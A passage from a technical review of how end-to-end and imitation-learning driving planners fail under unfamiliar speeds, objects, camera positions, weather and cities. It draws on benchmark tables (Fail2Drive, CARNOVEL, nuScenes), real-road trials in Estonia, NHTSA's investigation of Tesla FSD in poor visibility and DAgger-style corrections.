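| Zheng and colleagues | Data | Cameras and lidar | Safety and comfort slowed |
| Naumann and colleagues | Data, with some larger networks | Camera | Plateau from 256 hours |
| Jeon and colleagues | Data | Description of the scene | Plateau from about 10,000 scenes |

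One possible cause is that a network of fixed size eventually can't benefit from more data. Jeon and colleagues' policy has 1.4 million weights, close to the size of Waymo's smallest model. But a larger network did not help in NVIDIA's highway test. *WorldToken* (2026), a study of robot arms, also suggests that larger models may copy demonstrated actions more accurately without a comparable gain when they control the arm.

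Simulated images could also explain why the results differ. Waymo's models received the same kind of scene description in training and simulation, while NVIDIA's planner learned from real images and then drove on rendered ones. This can't explain the plateau that Jeon and colleagues found, since their policy uses no images. The studies also define failure differently, and rescoring Waymo's simulations for road departures and collisions would show how much this affects the results.

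### Trends within a family and across families

Even if Waymo's result holds generally, open-loop error can still be a poor way to choose between designs. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each family is one design trained at three sizes.

| Model | Displacement error | Failures per 100 drives | Rank by error | Rank by failures | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 1.2 m | 24 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
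| A, medium | 1.1 m | 14 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| A, large | 1.0 m | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| B, small | 0.9 m | 30 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B, medium | 0.8 m | 22 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B, large | 0.7 m | 18 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Within each family, a lower error always goes with fewer failures, so the rank correlation is 1. Across all six models, the squared differences add up to 36 and the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 36}{6 \times 35} = -0.03$$

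A developer who chose the model with the lowest error would get 18 failures instead of 8.

Family B might have low errors because it copies the car's measured speed, and family A might fail less because its training data include recoveries from drift. These differences shift all the models in a family together and can outweigh the effect of size. Real planners show a similar pattern. In the turning tests by Gao and colleagues, models with nearly equal EPDMS had very different pass rates.

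A small change, such as adding the speed reading as an input, can create a new family in this sense, and the new model's error is then no longer comparable with the old one's. A trend over a hundredfold range of compute also doesn't help much in comparing two models of nearly the same size, or in comparing checkpoints from one training run, where Klingner and colleagues found validation loss almost useless.

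### Speeds and conditions absent from training

None of the four studies tested a model at speeds missing from its training data. Waymo's dataset includes freeway driving, but its average speed is only about 20 km/h, calculated from its totals of 5.6 million miles and 447,000 hours. Naumann and colleagues used separate regions for training and testing but deliberately matched the mix of speeds, road types and lighting in the two.

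Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing a new speed. They removed two scenario types from training, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. The remaining data still contained highway driving and steering around obstacles at low speed. With 50,000 training clips, the planner's error was larger on the removed types than on similar familiar ones. With 2 million clips, the gap was much smaller, and the planner did better on the highway scenario than on some familiar types. More data apparently helped it combine a known manoeuvre with a known speed. But the test was open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would have stayed in control.

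Jeon and colleagues tested an unusual condition in closed loop by removing all the other vehicles from a scene. This should make driving easier, but the policy left the road more often. Training on more scenes reduced this effect without eliminating it. In an older study, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in one CARLA town and tested them in another, including in new weather. More demonstrations brought diminishing returns, and in some cases driving in unfamiliar surroundings became worse. They suggest that most of the additional data repeated common behaviour.

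The fitted curves therefore cannot predict how a model will drive at an unfamiliar speed. Failures at that speed could fall more slowly as data and compute grow, or level off at a much higher rate. If a fleet never exceeds 50 km/h, another million hours from it will contain no driving at 90 km/h. More data from a more varied fleet can include speeds that were missing before. For example, if one hour in 10,000 is above 110 km/h, a dataset of 1,000 hours will probably contain none, while 447,000 hours will contain about 45. The results for rare scenarios suggest that collecting such driving on purpose would be far cheaper than enlarging the whole dataset.

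Larger models may also take longer to compute a plan, and this delay matters more at higher speed. Baniodeh and colleagues do not describe any computing delay in their simulation, so their failure counts probably do not include its effect.

To test directly whether scale helps with unfamiliar speeds, researchers could remove all driving above 15 m/s from the training data, train one design at several scales, and run each model in closed loop at 10, 15, 20 and 25 m/s. They would compare these models with a second set trained on all speeds. If the performance gap between the two sets narrowed as the models grew, scale would be helping. If the gap stayed the same while open-loop error on the slow recordings kept falling, developers could not detect the problem from that error.

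## Simulated driving with unfamiliar objects, scenes and cameras

Researchers can use a simulator to put something unfamiliar in front of the car, such as hay bales across the road, and see how the car responds, rather than wait for rare situations to turn up in recordings. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a closed-loop benchmark of this kind, built in CARLA.

### Routes in pairs

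Models in CARLA are usually tested on the kinds of scenario they trained on, with the same few objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed 17 new classes of scenario and placed them on 100 routes in a large CARLA town. Each route is paired with a familiar version that has the same location, traffic and destination. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road in the familiar version of a route where a deer crosses. If a model stops for the pedestrian but hits the deer, the road layout and traffic density can't be the reason. The routes are short, averaging 219 m, so a failure usually has one obvious cause.

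The benchmark combines the Driving Score (DS) and the Success Rate (SR) in their harmonic mean:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2 \times \text{DS} \times \text{SR}}{\text{DS} + \text{SR}}$$

The harmonic mean of the Driving Score and the Success Rate stays close to the lower of the two, and it is zero whenever the Success Rate is zero. For example, a car that covers half of every route and then hits a wall has a Driving Score of 32.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.

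The researchers ran seven learned models with three random seeds each. They also ran PDMLite-F2D, a rule-based expert program that has access to the simulator's internal state.

| Model | Input | Success Rate, familiar | Success Rate, changed | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
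| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D | Simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 96.3 | 94.6 |

In relative terms, the learned models' Success Rate fell by 22.8% on average and their harmonic mean by 16.3%. The drop in Success Rate was 15 percentage points.

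The expert's harmonic mean fell by only 1.7%, so a car can drive the changed routes. The researchers had extended the expert's hand-written rules to cover the new scenarios, so this result does not show that such rules generalize better than learned ones.

A small fall in score doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. TCP failed 61% of the familiar routes, so its score had little room to fall. In one category, UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13. The researchers therefore based their detailed analysis on the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes.

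### Four kinds of change

The table gives each model's harmonic mean on the changed routes, with the relative change from the familiar twins in brackets.

| What the changed route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that training rarely or never showed | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |
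| Steering round something unfamiliar | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |

Scores fell most in scenes such as a blocked road, where trucks, vans or hay bales close off every lane and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. In one of these scenes, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. Even so, TransFuser++ had the smallest fall in harmonic mean on blocked roads of any model, at 26.7%, compared with 69.5% for PlanT 2.0.

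In another scenario, a large wall stands across the road, and on four of the five routes it carries a full-size picture of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the picture, and it correctly identified a vehicle there. The picture can't fully explain the failures, because PlanT 2.0 uses no images. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures distance and would register a flat surface. Since every score was 0, all four models also failed the fifth route, where the wall had no picture of a road.

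When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of runs, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7. Its written descriptions of the scene often included a car or cyclist that did not exist.

The average fall of 53.6% probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. For blocked roads, walls and walking pedestrians, the matching familiar scene contains no hazard, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a hazard as well as the effect of that hazard being unfamiliar. A matching scene with a familiar hazard, such as a queue of ordinary stationary cars, would have separated the two effects.

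The steering scenarios are a fairer comparison because both routes contain an obstacle. When the obstacle was an unfamiliar object, the harmonic means ranged from 11 to 23, even though the object was large and clearly visible. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar graphical style is unlikely to explain the low scores.

In the roadworks scenarios, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo from 76 to 56 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the large sign in place. The models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a sign or a row of cones, whether or not anything blocked the lane, which is another case of causal confusion.

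Models performed much better when they only had to slow down. These scenarios come closest to a pure input shift, since the correct action is the same on both routes. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, whose upright legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% when stickers or snow partly covered the signs. It still recognized the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalizes.

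Irrelevant objects caused the least trouble, except with PlanT 2.0, which swerved around a mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand in CARLA's roadworks. Gerstenecker and colleagues had already found this sensitivity to cones in open-loop tests. Such tests can evidently reveal the fault if the tester deliberately changes the scene. Measuring error on ordinary CARLA recordings would not reveal it, because cones in them nearly always mark roadworks.

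The 100 changed routes cover 17 classes, or about six routes per class, so the results for single scenarios are much less certain than the category averages.

### Models with perfect perception

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors can't explain its failures. It nevertheless had the largest overall fall of the seven models, 25%. It went from 5.6 points ahead of TransFuser++ on familiar routes to 2.7 points behind on changed ones. Its planner must have tied its manoeuvres to the sizes and arrangements of objects in its training data.

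This doesn't rule out perception as a cause in the other models. TransFuser++ failed to detect one large obstacle that stood out in its lidar data, and it also drove into a vehicle it had detected. Better detection might have prevented the first failure but not the second.

An earlier benchmark, CARNOVEL, gave a similar result. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. Models are trained in CARLA's Town01, then tested on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, none of which are in Town01. The table gives the percentage of trips completed without an infraction.

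| Model | Input | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | Lidar | 65.7% | 60% | 20% |
| Deep imitative model | Lidar | 74.3% | 70% | 20% |
| Learning by Cheating | Camera | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Teacher for Learning by Cheating | True simulator state | 2.9% | 5% | 0% |

Learning by Cheating trains a camera-based network to copy a teacher network that receives the true state of the simulator. The teacher's accurate information about the scene did not help on roads unlike those in training. The teacher did worse than its student on hills and roundabouts, and hardly better on unusual turns.

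Both Learning by Cheating and the deep imitative model scored almost 100% in an earlier CARLA challenge, where they trained in Town01 and drove in Town02. Filos and colleagues write that both score almost 0% on roundabouts, which slightly understates the 8% and 20% in their own table. The contrast shows that a new town may test very little if it contains familiar kinds of road.

CARNOVEL has no matching familiar scenes for comparison, so its scores reflect both unfamiliarity and the ordinary difficulty of driving through, say, a roundabout. It also has only four to seven routes of each kind, with ten trials on each. It usefully tests whether a model's uncertainty rises before a crash. In 50 crashes, disagreement between several separately trained networks gave a usable warning four seconds earlier, but the probability that the deep imitative model assigned to its own plan did not.

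### Higher scores with the same gap

Newer models do better on Fail2Drive, but mostly on familiar and changed routes alike. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five of them, including its own model. Their harmonic mean falls by 12% to 23% from familiar to changed routes. The average fall is 16.4%, practically the same as for the original seven models.

| Model | Success Rate, familiar | Success Rate, changed | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, changed |
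|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 75.2 | 65.5 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 85.3 | 74.9 |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 84.8 | 65.6 |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 91.7 | 74.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 93.3 | 78.3 |

BridgeDrive fails five times as many changed routes as familiar ones. On Bench2Drive, the standard closed-loop benchmark, its Driving Score of 96.3 is almost level with the rule-based expert's 97.0, but on the changed routes of Fail2Drive it is 12 points behind. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) narrow this gap by adding a control system, but they refined that system on 68 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes.

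### What the pairs leave out

Pairing removes the effects of location and traffic setup, but not the simulator's other effects. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads, though they argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness in reality. This is doubtful for a model trained on real recordings, since a network that has seen thousands of real obstacles might avoid a real hay bale but fail to recognize CARLA's version of one. The models they tested learned to drive in a simulator with few objects, so the results reflect that training data as well as the models' designs.

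Scripts also determine much of what other road users do. A lorry that blocks the road vanishes after a minute, whereas a real driver might wave the car past or reverse out of the way. Even with an identical setup, traffic in the two runs diverges once the model brakes or swerves differently on the changed route, because other vehicles react.

Fail2Drive does not vary speed as a separate factor. Its routes include roads with different speed limits, but both routes in a pair use the same road. Speed changed only because of the models' own decisions, as when PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower past irrelevant objects. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model that stops for a deer at 30 km/h would also stop at 60 km/h, where braking at the same rate takes four times the distance.

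### Cameras in a new position

Installing a model in a taller or longer vehicle can also give it unfamiliar images of a familiar road. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on nuScenes scenes re-rendered from five other camera positions. The road and the recorded path stay the same, so only the input images change. The test is open-loop, and the table gives the L2 error in metres.

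| Planner | Original position | Tilted +5° | Tilted −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no camera) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BEV-Planner | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
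| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |

AD-MLP has the lowest error in every column, but its constant score is not evidence of robustness, because it plans from the car's own motion and moving the cameras doesn't change its input. Like Ego-MLP, it scores well because cars in nuScenes mostly keep their current speed and direction. In closed loop, it could not detect a bend or a stopped car.

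VAD's error may stay steady for a similar reason. The version with an error of 0.72 m appears to be the one that uses ego status in its bird's-eye view.

Some camera changes also raised collision rates while barely changing displacement error. When the cameras tilted by −10°, BEV-Planner's error fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.54 m, while the share of its plans with a collision rose from 0.22% to 0.76%. Raising the cameras by a metre added 1 cm to VAD's error but more than doubled its collision rate, from 0.22% to 0.47%.

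Hashimoto and colleagues traced the worst failure to how their own planner, which extends World4Drive, uses the cameras' mounting positions. The planner estimates the distance of every pixel and uses the camera's mounting position to work out where that pixel lies in space. Moving the cameras a metre forward raised its error from 0.49 to 6.61 m. When the researchers kept the new images but gave the planner the old mounting positions, which were now wrong, the error dropped to 0.51 m.

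The failure therefore came from coordinates that were correct but unlike any in the training data. The new images and any flaws in their rendering did almost no harm. An accurate speed reading above the recorded range could make a model fail in the same way as the unfamiliar coordinates.

### Snow, night and new cities

Researchers often test planners in bad weather by adding it to recorded images. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this on nuScenes at the highest severity setting. The table gives the L2 error, then the collision rate, for three of their six planners before any adaptation.

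| Images | UniAD | DiffusionDrive | CoIRL-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.63 m, 0.18% |
| Fog | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 0.64 m, 0.36% |
| Snow | 1.18 m, 0.97% | 1.03 m, 0.40% | 0.64 m, 0.53% |
| Changed brightness | 0.98 m, 0.33% | 0.75 m, 0.20% | 0.66 m, 0.26% |
| Random noise | 1.38 m, 0.95% | 0.77 m, 0.29% | 0.65 m, 0.25% |

Snow raised CoIRL-AD's displacement error by one centimetre but almost tripled its collision rate. Collisions are rare in this test, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

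Artificial snow affects only the images. Real snow also reduces grip, so a car has to brake earlier and take bends more slowly, which is a task shift. These tests leave out that task shift, which depends more on speed than the change in the images does.

*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of CILRS, an older imitation policy, driving at night with glare in CARLA. The policy succeeded in 55.1% of drives in its training town and 50.8% in a new one. Adding a module that supplies thermal information, without retraining the policy, raised these rates to 94.2% and 91.5%. Poor visibility therefore accounted for most of the failures, and the new town for few. However, the two towns have different routes, so the small difference between them may not be due to unfamiliarity alone.

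A new real city can affect a planner far more than a new simulated town. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports that, in open-loop tests on nuPlan recordings from Singapore, a planner's plans lay 8.64 m to the side of the recorded path, more than two lane widths. Further training on nuPlan's other three cities reduced this to 5.60 m, even though traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in the other cities.

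These figures don't show whether the new city is simply harder to drive in. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) provides a partial control by testing policies from Singapore in Boston and Pittsburgh and comparing them with versions adapted to each city using a reward, without recordings of local drivers. The adapted versions did substantially better, so the difficulty of the streets can't fully explain the original policies' results.

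## Evidence from full-size vehicles on real roads

The University of Tartu team ran its full-size car on real roads more slowly than humans had driven in the training data, so that a safety driver could take over before the car left its lane. This difference in speed makes the results harder to interpret.

### Rally roads in Estonia

In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022), Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues trained steering networks on 460 km of human driving, mostly on the quiet gravel roads of Rally Estonia. Some networks received images from a forward-facing camera, and others received lidar images, whose pixels record distance, reflected laser light and ambient light.

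A Lexus then drove 4.3 km of narrow road in both directions. The network controlled only the steering, and the safety driver took over whenever the car seemed in danger. The researchers did not count interventions at junctions or those made because of other traffic. The table covers only models that had not trained on this road. Its last column gives each model's mean absolute error, in degrees of steering-wheel angle, on recordings of human driving on the same road, made in a similar season with a similar sensor setup.

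| Condition | Models | Metres per intervention | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn daylight | Three lidar models | 2,811 to 4,233 | 5.9° to 6.1° |
| Spring daylight | Three camera models | 1,199 to 4,232 | 6.3° to 6.7° |
| Autumn daylight, red and blue swapped | Three camera models | 665 to 744 | 6.9° to 7.5° |
| Spring daylight, lidar moved forward on the roof | Three lidar models | 252 to 481 | 7.5° to 9.6° |
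| Night | One lidar model, two runs | 1,027 and 2,792 | – |
| Snow | Three lidar models | 226 to 425 | – |

A software mistake swapped the colours, and the team had not planned to test the moved lidar either. Both cases show how sensitive the networks were to changes that would hardly trouble a human driver. Even shifting the crop of the lidar image by one pixel visibly changed the car's position on the road.

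The camera models steered off the road immediately at night and on snow. They were still receiving images with swapped colours, but that fault can't fully explain the failures, because by day the models had driven over 600 m between interventions despite it.

The paper describes the lidar models' drop in performance at night as minimal, but one of them needed 11 interventions in about 17 km at night, compared with 2 over a similar distance by day. On snow, the lidar models drove reasonably well in forest but failed to stay on the road between open fields. Snow makes the road slippery in both places, so unfamiliar input explains the failure better than poor grip does.

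Over 17 daytime drives without snow, open-loop error and distance per intervention had a Pearson correlation of −0.76. This is stronger than most of the correlations from simulated driving, but the comparison favours open-loop testing in two ways.

First, the team measured error on recordings that matched each test condition. A developer with only the original recordings would have had no warning that moving the lidar would affect the driving. Even the error on matched recordings understated how much the driving worsened. For the three models in the table, moving the lidar raised that error by 27% to 64%, while the distance per intervention fell to about a tenth of its previous value.

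Second, the 17 drives include those with swapped colours or a moved lidar, which were bad on both measures. Without them, the correlation is −0.71. It weakens to −0.42 without a lidar model whose error was measured on recordings that were also in its training data. Both exclusions together leave eight drives, too few to distinguish −0.42 from zero.

### Testing at 80% of human speed

In all these drives, the Lexus travelled at 80% of the speed a human had driven at the same place. The team tried 100% but judged it too dangerous with the weaker models. Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, came to the same conclusion and also used 80%, or up to 40 km/h. The lidar paper does not mention lower speeds, but Tampuu and colleagues later reported speeds as low as half of human speed in their earlier full-size tests.

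Driving slower is safer for the people in the car, but it may also give the model a task it never learned. If the steering responds 0.2 s late, a human driving at 50 km/h has to turn the wheel 2.8 m before the car should start turning, but at 40 km/h the distance is only 2.2 m. A model that copies the human at the lower speed therefore turns about 0.6 m too soon. On a bend of 50 m radius, this puts the car 0.2 m inside its intended path after 20 m if nothing corrects it, or almost 0.6 m inside at half the human's speed. A good model could therefore look poor in a slow test, as Tampuu and colleagues warn.

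Slow driving can also make a model look better than it is, because the car travels less far during any delay and the safety driver has more time to see whether a drift corrects itself. The testers considered full speed more dangerous, even though it was the familiar speed for these models. The hazards of going faster apparently outweighed any benefit of familiarity, at least for the weaker models. The small cars that failed when slowed down underwent a larger change in speed, by a factor of 1.6 compared with 1.25 for the full-size cars.

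A lower speed can also hide the effect of slow hardware. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) describes road tests at 25 to 40 km/h, below the speed limits. The networks updated their output ten times a second, so at 40 km/h the car travelled 1.1 m between updates. The researchers expected steering latency to worsen the results at higher speeds.

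Neither Tartu study reports interventions at more than one speed, so neither shows how much the choice of 80% matters. A comparison would need many runs, because the counts vary widely. One network in the study by Balesni and colleagues needed 1, 7 and 1 interventions in three runs over the same road, even after the team had discarded each model's worst run. If a model averaged two interventions per run at one speed and four at another, detecting the difference reliably would take about 12 runs at each speed, or eight hours of driving in total, and more if the weather added variation.

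Researchers could avoid the dangerous full-speed runs by comparing runs at 60% and 80% of human speed. They would also need a control model trained on human driving at the lower speed. Recording this data on public roads is awkward because, as Tampuu and colleagues note, driving slowly can disturb traffic and is often illegal.

A simulator built from real recordings might allow full-speed tests without the danger. Balesni and colleagues retested their six types of model in VISTA, which shifts the viewpoint of a recorded drive to follow the simulated car. Crashes in VISTA had a correlation of 0.875 with interventions on the road. This figure is probably too high, because they used the recording that agreed best with the road results.

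### Released planners in a new car

Developers can now download trained planners instead of training their own, but their car may have different cameras from those used in training and may drive in a different city. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Benchmark*, using a recording of 51 minutes of ordinary human driving over 13.2 km of downtown streets. They scored 13 released planners on part of the recording, using an extended NAVSIM score that adds rules for stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

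The 13 planners scored between 0.646 and 0.782, compared with 0.913 for the human driver and 0.880 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. Their most common fault was planning a path into a stopped car ahead when a queue began to move. Nine of them did so in at least half the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue.

Benchmark scores only weakly predicted how the planners ranked on these streets. Earlier comparisons by Wang, Gao and their colleagues give PDM Scores for five of the planners, and the rank correlation between those scores and the new ones is 0.30, which is a very rough estimate with so few planners.

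The researchers then tried to adapt another planner, SimWAM. Re-rendering the front camera's images to match the camera used in SimWAM's training raised its score over the whole recording from 0.623 to 0.691 without changing any weights. They next trained it to imitate the local recordings, then compared several forms of reinforcement learning, two of which appear in the table. The table's results are for a part of the city held out of training. The closed-loop columns show percentages of 90 simulated events, and one event can count as more than one kind of failure.

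| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Imitation of local driving | 0.784 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then rewards for whole plans | 0.809 | 78.1 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then rewards for executed driving | 0.785 | 95.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Imitation raised the open-loop score considerably, but the planner succeeded in only two more events. It no longer stalled, but it collided more often and broke more traffic rules. The planner drove worst when it was rewarded for high-scoring plans, although its open-loop score was then at its highest.

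Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to speed. They kept the camera images fixed, varied the speed reading, and measured how much the plan's initial speed exceeded the reading. The difference was 0.18 m/s for the released planner, 0.64 m/s after imitation training, and 0.70 m/s after training on whole-plan rewards.

In closed loop, the car follows only the first 0.53 seconds of each plan before planning again. If each new plan raised the speed by 0.64 m/s, the car would gain 4.5 m/s over seven plans, in under four seconds, unless something in the scene made the planner slow down. This error hardly affects the open-loop score. When the researchers made the first part of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

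Each plan leaves the car slightly faster for the next one, causing a policy-induced shift in speed instead of position. To correct this, the researchers updated the planner's speed and position inputs according to its own decisions, but still took the images from the recording. They rewarded the planner for the quality of the resulting drive and for speed changes close to those of human drivers. This reduced the speed difference to −0.07 m/s. Because the method didn't require generating new video, a practice drive took 0.9 seconds to compute instead of 17.

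The study does not report any of the planners driving on a real road. In the closed-loop test, a generative model produced the camera images, and other road users repeated their recorded movements. Each event lasted four seconds. The researchers chose half of the events because the released planner had failed on them in open-loop testing, so the percentages do not represent ordinary driving. The training and test data came from the same car in the same city, so the results do not show whether the repair would work in snow, in another car or in another city.

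Whole-plan rewards sometimes make driving worse, but they improved it when the researchers repeated the training on NAVSIM recordings. The open-loop score rose from 0.862 to 0.880, and closed-loop success rose from 88.3% to 89.6%.

The researchers also tested object detectors on the new cars. On a car with five cameras, one detector had a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.041. Re-rendering the images to match the detector's original cameras raised this to 0.200, and correcting for camera height raised it to 0.207.

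The detector combines frames in a memory that it was trained to update every half second, but the new cameras supplied ten frames a second. Restoring the half-second interval produced the largest gain, doubling the score to 0.420 without any further training. A higher frame rate makes consecutive frames more alike, as slower driving does, but it also shortens the period that the memory covers, so the result is only partly comparable to a change of speed.

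### Crashes in poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes records of its investigations into systems in public use. One investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which uses only cameras to observe the road and requires a human to supervise it.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It examined whether Tesla's FSD recognized when glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired its cameras, and whether it warned the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. In crashes that NHTSA learned of from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead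 or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Electrek, describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pursues a recall. It also reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July, including one about an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still under way.

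These records show that difficult conditions affect deployed systems, but not that imitation learning caused the crashes. Companies disclose little about how they train these systems, which do not learn only by imitation. Glare may be familiar to a system trained on data from a large fleet. It can hide a vehicle from the camera completely, and more training examples would not restore the missing information. Radar might provide it, which could explain NHTSA's interest in the internal document.

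The nine crashes do not show how much poor visibility raises the risk. NHTSA was looking specifically for crashes in such conditions, and its closing document does not give the distance driven in them. Comparing crash rates would require knowing how far FSD drove in glare and in clear weather, preferably on similar roads at similar speeds. The human supervisors also failed to prevent these crashes, so the count partly reflects how attentive they were.

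Traffic violations are a concern as well as poor visibility. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* mentions a separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, into more than 50 reports of such violations with FSD.

The crash reports are incomplete. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes reports in which Tesla had blacked out the account of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell which system was driving or how Tesla had trained it.

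## Experiments with remedies

Experiments with remedies can sometimes isolate what made a driving model fail, which crash reports rarely do. If developers change one part of a system and a failure becomes rarer, that part probably contributed to the failure. This works best when they also test the remedy with each of its parts removed in turn.

### Corrections where the model went wrong

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined 68 failures of the camera-based model SimLingo on Bench2Drive and found that 53 involved a collision. SimLingo encountered near-collisions much more often in these drives than in its training data, so they used a form of DAgger, in which an expert labels situations that the model itself has reached.

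When SimLingo commits an infraction on a training route in CARLA, a rule-based expert takes over. The researchers keep the two seconds before and the two seconds after the takeover. For the frames before it, they compute what SimLingo should have done and simulate the result. The usual expert brakes along a fixed route, but in almost 30% of these frames its plan would still have led to a collision. The new expert can also shift the path sideways by up to 3 m or, at a junction, slow down instead of stopping. It picks an option that avoids the collision and stays within the permitted lanes.

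In a second set of drives, the expert took over before the crash, close to the last moment when the crash was still avoidable in simulation. The expert reacted only to road users within SimLingo's camera view, because SimLingo could not learn to react to those it couldn't see. The researchers then trained SimLingo further on about 51,000 samples from these drives, mixed with some of its original data.

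| Model | Driving Score | Success Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, published result | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| SimLingo, the version trained further | 86.59 | 66.36% |
| Conventional DAgger with the usual expert | 87.85 | 66.66% |
| RoG-DAgger without frames from before the takeover | 88.05 | 68.04% |
| RoG-DAgger without the extra paths and speeds | 88.71 | 68.94% |
| RoG-DAgger without early takeovers | 88.65 | 69.86% |
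| RoG-DAgger without the limit on the expert's view | 88.96 | 69.86% |
| RoG-DAgger, complete | 90.34 | 73.51% |

Zhong and colleagues report gains of 5.3 points in Driving Score and 6.2 points in Success Rate over SimLingo's published result. Compared with the version of SimLingo they trained further, the gains are 3.8 and 7.2 points.

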